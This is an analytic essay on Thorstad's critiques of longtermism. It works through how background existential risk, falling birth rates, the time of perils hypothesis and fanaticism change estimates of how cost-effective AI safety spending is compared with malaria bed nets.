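An absolute cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by f percentage points is worth f × v/r, so a cut of one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Ord agrees and says he made broadly the same point in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

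If later centuries are better or more populous, so that the value of a century grows in proportion to time, cutting a risk r by a fraction f is worth f × v/r, where v is the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth f × v(2 − r)/r². At 20% risk, a 10% relative cut is then worth 0.5 times the value of the present century with linear growth and 4.5 times with quadratic growth. At 0.2% risk, the same cut is worth 50 times with linear growth and 49,950 times with quadratic growth. Growth raises the value of the cut much more when risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to reach the most valuable centuries.

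Making the cut permanent also adds less value than one might expect. If every century has the same value and carries a 20% risk, lowering that risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century. Lowering it by 90%, to 2%, in every century is worth only 45 times as much as the present century.

### What happens to the AI estimate?

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would avert 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, that costs $1 per expected life saved. In the Simple Model, with 10 billion lives and a total risk of 20% per century, preventing extinction saves only 50 billion lives. The same $1 billion then saves 500,000 expected lives, at $2,000 each.

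| Risk from AI this century | Total risk in every century | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Not counted (10¹⁴ future lives) | $1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | 20% | $2,000 |
| 5% | 20% | $40 |
| 10% | 20% | $20 |

All of these costs are below $4,000, so AI safety still saves more lives per dollar than nets. The cost in the last four rows is $10 divided by AI's share of total existential risk. It stays below $4,000 if AI accounts for more than 0.25% of that total and $1 billion averts 1% of the risk from AI.

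But there is much less room for error. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, $1 billion must now avert 0.5% of AI catastrophes to match nets, up from 0.00025%. Greaves and MacAskill assumed it would avert 1%, only twice the new threshold. For someone who thinks AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, the threshold is 0.005%, and their assumption is still 200 times higher.

Counting future generations also changes the result far less. At a 10% risk from AI, the same $1 billion saves people alive today at $125 each. Including everyone who might live later lowers the cost to $20 per life, about a sixth as much.

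A constant risk is an odd assumption for AI in particular. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, argues that superintelligent AI may be a one-time risk. If AI causes 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk this century and none afterwards, later centuries have a 10% risk. Humanity then has an expected ten centuries at stake instead of five, and the cost per life falls from $20 to $10. That is 0.1 lives per dollar, still far below the 10 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

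### Will there be enough people?

The Simple Model has 10 billion lives in every century, but birth rates may not support that many. Thorstad notes that the average number of children per woman has fallen from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3, and that demographers expect the world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion. In many countries the average is already well below 2, which is roughly the number needed to keep a population stable.

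Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population further and faster than most people realise. In their projection, as Thorstad reports it, the average settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. *Depopulation and longtermism*, the later version of the chapter, compares this with about 120 billion births so far. On this path, about four-fifths of all human births have already happened.

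A rough calculation gives a similar number. About 4 billion babies are born every 30 years. If women have 1.66 children on average instead of 2, each generation is 17% smaller than the last, so total births come to about 4 billion divided by 0.17, or 24 billion.

With 25 billion births to come and 8 billion people alive today, extinction would mean the loss of 33 billion lives. If there were no other risks, AI safety work would cost about $3,000 per life saved at a 0.1% risk from AI. Adding a 20% risk per century from other catastrophes raises this only to about $3,700, because most of the births would happen in the next 200 years. The two corrections therefore overlap, since other catastrophes remove less from a future that falling birth rates have already shortened. At a 10% risk from AI, the cost is about $37 per life, and AI safety work is still a hundred times as cost-effective as bed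 nets.

Population trends could also make nets more valuable. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) point out in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that the usual argument for preventing extinction assumes humanity recovers from any smaller disaster. In one standard model, the number of children people have depends on social norms, not income. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves the population permanently half as large as it would have been. Likewise, saving one life today makes the population permanently slightly larger.

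If that model is right, a large future raises the value of nets and AI safety by the same factor, so the comparison is the same as when only people alive today count: nets are more cost-effective if the risk from AI is 0.1% and less cost-effective if it is 5%. This holds whether the future contains 10¹⁴ lives or 10²⁴. But it requires the effect of each saved life to last forever, which is a strong assumption. In a model where natural resources limit the population, it eventually recovers and the effect disappears.

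### Replies about population

In a discussion started by *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that birth rates will probably rise again, because groups that have more children make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already answered that birth rates are falling quickly even in those groups, that children often don't share their parents' views on family size, and that the process would take many centuries. That delay would hardly matter if humanity were going to last a million years, but it matters a great deal if the risk is 20% per century, because humanity would then have only an 11% chance of lasting ten more centuries.

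Another possibility is digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Greenblatt says some people want to create vast numbers of them and no group clearly opposes this. Thorstad left them out of his projections, but he agrees they could multiply far more readily than humans if someone programmed them to value expansion. He adds that anyone who finds this persuasive may have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of the safety and well-being of humans.

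The strongest reply to Thorstad's argument is Greaves and MacAskill's point that the largest possible futures account for most of the average number of future lives. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, says that if there is a 1% chance that people will try to create as many lives as possible, the expected number of lives falls by only a factor of 100. The blogger adds that a space civilisation could be worth a huge amount even if it destroyed itself after 10,000 years.

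Thorstad's own tables support this. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the solar system allow 10¹⁹ lives per century, and Thorstad calculates that a 20% risk per century would still leave 4 × 10¹⁹ expected lives. He generously assumes that the settlements already exist, but if they took 1,000 years to build, preventing extinction today would still save about 5 × 10¹⁸ expected lives.

In a podcast quoted in the same discussion, Thorstad described his strategy as "shedding zeros". Longtermists tell him that their estimates could lose eight zeros to demography, or nine to background risk, and existential risk reduction would still be the better choice. He thinks each answer works on its own but "can't just keep being repeated", because the lost zeros add up.

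With 10²⁴ future lives and a 0.1% risk from AI, AI safety saves 40 trillion times as many expected lives per dollar as bed nets, so Thorstad has to remove more than thirteen zeros from the estimate to reverse the ranking. If the 10²⁴ comes from a 0.1% chance of settling the solar system, a constant 20% risk removes about eight of them, even if the settlements are finished in 1,000 years. To remove the rest through falling birth rates, he would have to put the chance of settlement on that scale below about one in 200 million.

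It is hard to be that confident about how many children people, or digital minds, will have in a thousand years. Ord suggests that a better criticism might accept the expected values as roughly correct and question whether people should rely on expected value when so much of it comes from very unlikely futures.

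## Will existential risk fall far enough to restore the very large estimates?

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% in every century, $1 billion of AI safety work saves lives at $2,000 each rather than $1 each. But many people who think the risk is that high today expect it to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period.

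The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit that power and pass through this period safely, while the rest perish. Ord takes up the idea in *The Precipice*, where he puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and attributes the risk more to a lack of wisdom than to an excess of technology.

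In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that a fall in existential risk could make preventing extinction enormously valuable. But he thinks the risk would have to fall soon and very far, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting this weak.

### How much a fall in risk is worth

Thorstad's model has N dangerous centuries, each with risk r, followed by a lower risk s in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

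f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

where v is the value of one century and S = v(1 − s)/s is the value of the whole safe future. The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed f × v. The part after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so the chance of reaching the safe period rises by 1.6 points. That period is worth 999 centuries like this one, so the increase is worth about 16 centuries.

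The table gives Thorstad's results for the same 10% cut, in multiples of the value of the present century. With a constant 20% risk, the cut is worth 0.1.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for two centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but the 16 in his table is correct.)

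He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

An annual risk can also sound low and still be too high to restore the very large estimates. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the Stern Review on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

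If two dangerous centuries are followed by a 0.1% risk, the cost of AI safety falls to $12.50 per life if AI's share of this century's risk is 0.1%, and to about 12 cents if it is 10%. With ten dangerous centuries, the costs are $72 and 72 cents. With fifty, they are back to $2,000 and $20.

If the later risk is 0.01%, the $12.50 falls to $1.25, close to the original $1, because humanity, if it survives this century, can then expect about 8,000 more. But this is still far from Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which uses 10²⁴ future lives. To reach that number, people would also have to fill the solar system with 10¹⁹ lives per century and keep the risk below about 1 in 125,000 per century.

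If the dangerous period is short, a relative cut in risk is also no longer worth the same at every level of risk. If the danger ends after this century, halving a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk. With N dangerous centuries, a given relative cut raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk is 1/N per century, which is 50% for two centuries and 2% for fifty.

Vasco Grilo, commenting in the discussion Mathers started, doubts that preventing an early extinction raises the chance of reaching safety by much. He thinks the easiest way to prevent extinction in one year is to postpone it to the next. This is a reasonable worry about AI, since a company that avoids one disaster may face the same danger with its next system. The model assumes that if humanity survives this century, it has the normal odds of surviving the next.

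### Growing wisdom

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stay much the same. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

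Thorstad argues that a country with 5% of the world's population already has a reason to protect that 5%, so a world government, which would protect everyone, would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. (He says many countries are this large, but only India and China are. For the United States, the factor is about 24.) He also doubts that voters would accept a more patient government, one that cared much more about distant generations than they do.

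The factor of twenty isn't really a limit on how far a government could reduce the risk, because it measures how much more the government would care. And people don't need much patience to worry about a 20% risk, which threatens them and their children. But this motive weakens as the risk falls. Reducing the risk from 0.1% per century to 0.01% would save very few people alive at the time, so people would have to do it mainly for later generations.

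### Buying safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe.

In Aschenbrenner's model, workers and technology produce either consumption goods, C, or safety, H, and the risk is proportional to Cᵃ / Hᵇ, where a and b are constants. If both constants are 1, and consumption grows tenfold while safety grows a thousandfold, the risk falls by a factor of 100. He proves that under certain conditions the best use of resources makes the risk rise at first and then fall exponentially towards zero. Humanity then has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

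Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts that it applies to the main dangers. Consumption causes climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology itself. In the model, technology helps produce both consumption and safety, so Aschenbrenner's proofs may not hold if technology is the source of the risk.

Safety technology can also be dangerous. To stop a large asteroid, people would need a way to change its course, and somebody could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord and others therefore think that developing it would be a bad idea.

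Thorstad also objects that Aschenbrenner describes what societies would do if they allocated resources optimally. Real countries have an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes. This seems the more serious of Thorstad's two objections, because richer people will want more safety whatever causes the danger, but they may still fail to pay for it together.

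### Leaving Earth

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle other planets, because a single disaster could destroy a species that lives on only one. Thorstad accepts that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. He puts the risk from climate change, which settlements elsewhere might also survive, at 1 in 1,000.

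Most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered diseases. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people who could infect everyone on Earth could probably infect a nearby planet too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but nobody will build them for many millennia, which is much too late for them to keep the time of perils short.

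He is probably right about AI. A Mars settlement might offer more protection from disease than he allows, since it would have sealed buildings and months between arrivals. But a virus designed to spread without symptoms before killing anyone could still reach it.

### Could AI end the danger?

A well-aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that reliably acts as they intend, might reduce all these risks at once. Thorstad set this argument aside in a footnote to his 2022 paper, which he kept in the final version, saying it raised too many questions for the space he had. His example, from Bostrom, is a single entity that controls human civilisation and manages existential risks.

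*Time of perils*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes a broader case from the researcher Carl Shulman, who gave seven reasons in 2022 for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would protect people from engineered diseases, and local production would make economies easier to rebuild. Aligned AI would stop misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

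This is the most promising argument for a sharp fall in risk, because such an AI could reduce man-made risks and do so quickly. But the AI would have to be aligned and stay aligned. A system that can enforce a treaty for a billion years could also keep a dictator in power for as long, which would be an existential catastrophe. If rival powers each had such a system, there might be no single enforcer.

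Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis" in a separate paper, which he discussed on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025. The hypothesis is that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks it needs much better support, though he mentions that other researchers have built models in its favour.

Even if he is right, slower progress in AI could still end the time of perils, since the best cases in his table allow two centuries. Doubts about superintelligence are also reasons to think AI is less dangerous. Ord attributes about 10 of his 17 percentage points of risk to AI. Without them, the risk would be about 7% per century, and if it stayed constant, humanity could expect to last around fifteen centuries instead of six.

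A commenter in Mathers's discussion asked why people who are pessimistic about aligning AI don't give to malaria charities instead. If AI is a one-time danger, pessimism alone is no reason to do so. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 11% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 81%, because each adds one percentage point to the chance of a safe future. The choice depends on whether donations can produce that increase.

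### Is a 1% chance of safety enough?

Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a lasting safe state. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that much lower odds would be enough, because a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high in expectation, even if the other 99% is assigned to models in which they are low. Ryan Greenblatt cited Shulman's argument as the reply to Thorstad on background risk.

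Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The 10% cut is worth 160 centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second. On average, it is worth 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as it would be if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

| Chance of lasting safety | Value of a 10% cut, in present centuries | AI safety cost per life, 0.1% AI risk | AI safety cost per life, 10% AI risk |
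|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | $2,000 | $20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 | $1,700 | $17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.26 | $770 | $7.70 |
| 1% | 1.7 | $118 | $1.18 |
| 10% | 16 | $12 | 12 cents |
| 50% | 80 | $2.50 | 2.5 cents |

Assuming a constant risk obscures this possibility because it ignores the evidence that survival would provide. If humanity were still here in 30 centuries, the 1% chance of lasting safety would have risen to about 84%, because a civilisation with a 20% risk would almost certainly have died out by then. Shulman cites a similar result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who found that the average discount rate over long periods approaches the lowest plausible rate.

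These figures assume that $1 billion reduces the risk equally in both cases. If humanity is most likely to reach safety when AI was never very dangerous, there is less risk to remove in the case where survival matters most, so the true value is lower.

Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post from December 2025. He objects to giving a claim a probability such as 1% without much evidence for it. Anybody can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He is willing to give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

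The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible, but the versions behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims. They require existential risk to be 10% to 20% this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. He wants longtermists to argue for the probability they use.

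In the comments, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for 1%. He complained that Thorstad argues in his papers as if it were enough to show that the hypothesis is unsupported. In the 2022 paper, Thorstad does call the hypothesis "probably false" and then question the importance of preventing extinction. That step fails if a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would restore most of the value.

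But Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend the number. In the table, a 1 in 10,000 chance of safety makes almost no difference, but much smaller chances matter when future populations are larger. If safety also means 10¹⁹ lives per century, a chance of less than one in a trillion doubles the value of the cut in risk.

The carols are a poor comparison, because people have a strong and lasting reason to want a low risk of extinction and will work towards it. A 20% risk per century must also be very recent, since humans have existed for about 300,000 years and could not have survived at that rate. Anyone who accepts the figure therefore already believes that existential risk can change enormously in a short time. This doesn't prove that the risk will fall by a factor of 2,000 and stay there, but a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ looks far too low.

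### Choosing by very small probabilities

Some philosophers think people shouldn't follow expected value when nearly all of it comes from a tiny chance of a vast payoff. Doing so is known as fanaticism. Christian Tarsney, quoted in Mathers's discussion, finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities.

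Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities aren't small enough to ignore, at least for a whole society. People wear seat belts even though the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is only about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

That is a good answer if the aim is to save people alive today. But the largest estimates also require other things to go right. If there is a 1% chance that risk will fall after two centuries, an 80% chance that humanity will survive the second century, and a 0.1% chance that it will then settle the solar system, the probability that the $1 billion leads to that future is about 1 in 12 billion.

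Thorstad lists thresholds below which different writers would ignore a probability: about 10⁻⁵ for Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ for Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the philosopher Bradley Monton. One in 12 billion is well below the first two and well above Monton's. But a donor who gives $4,000 of the $1 billion has a chance of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of bringing about the vast future, which is just below Monton's threshold.

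It seems wrong for the answer to depend on whether people count their donations separately or together. The same problem arises with seat belts. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year and ignores every one-in-a-million risk will accumulate a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying over fifty years.

Thorstad also mentions people who think other duties, such as those of justice, can outweigh doing the most good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that these duties give way when the stakes are very high. For their argument to apply, AI safety has to be much better than the alternatives. At $118 per life, it saves 34 times as many lives per dollar as nets, which may or may not be enough.

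Another difficulty is cluelessness, or having no idea whether an action will do more good or harm in the long run. In another paper, Thorstad argues that the good and bad long-term effects of most actions are hard to predict and tend to cancel out. In Mathers's discussion, the economist Philip Trammell replied that a donor can always pay for asteroid monitoring, whose effects are easy to predict. But further asteroid detection would match nets only if the future held about 10¹⁷ lives, and even the best case in Thorstad's table gives only 8 × 10¹³. Without space settlement, the donor must choose between a predictable project that saves too few lives and AI work that might backfire. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research first, but that is more useful to a government than to somebody donating this year.

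People can also be risk-averse without ignoring small probabilities. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examined the time of perils as part of a series by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on alternatives to maximising expected value. One simple model of risk aversion weights each future century by the square of the chance that humanity reaches it. A century that humanity has an 80% chance of reaching then counts for 64% of its value, and one with a 1% chance counts for 0.01%.

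Under the squared rule, a 1% chance of lasting safety raises the value of cutting this century's risk by only about an eighth, compared with 17-fold under expected value. The cost per life saved through AI safety rises from $118 back to about $2,000, which is still half the cost of nets. Adding a 0.1% chance that a safe humanity fills the solar system would multiply the value of cutting the risk by about 940,000 under expected value, but by only a little over a hundred under the squared rule.
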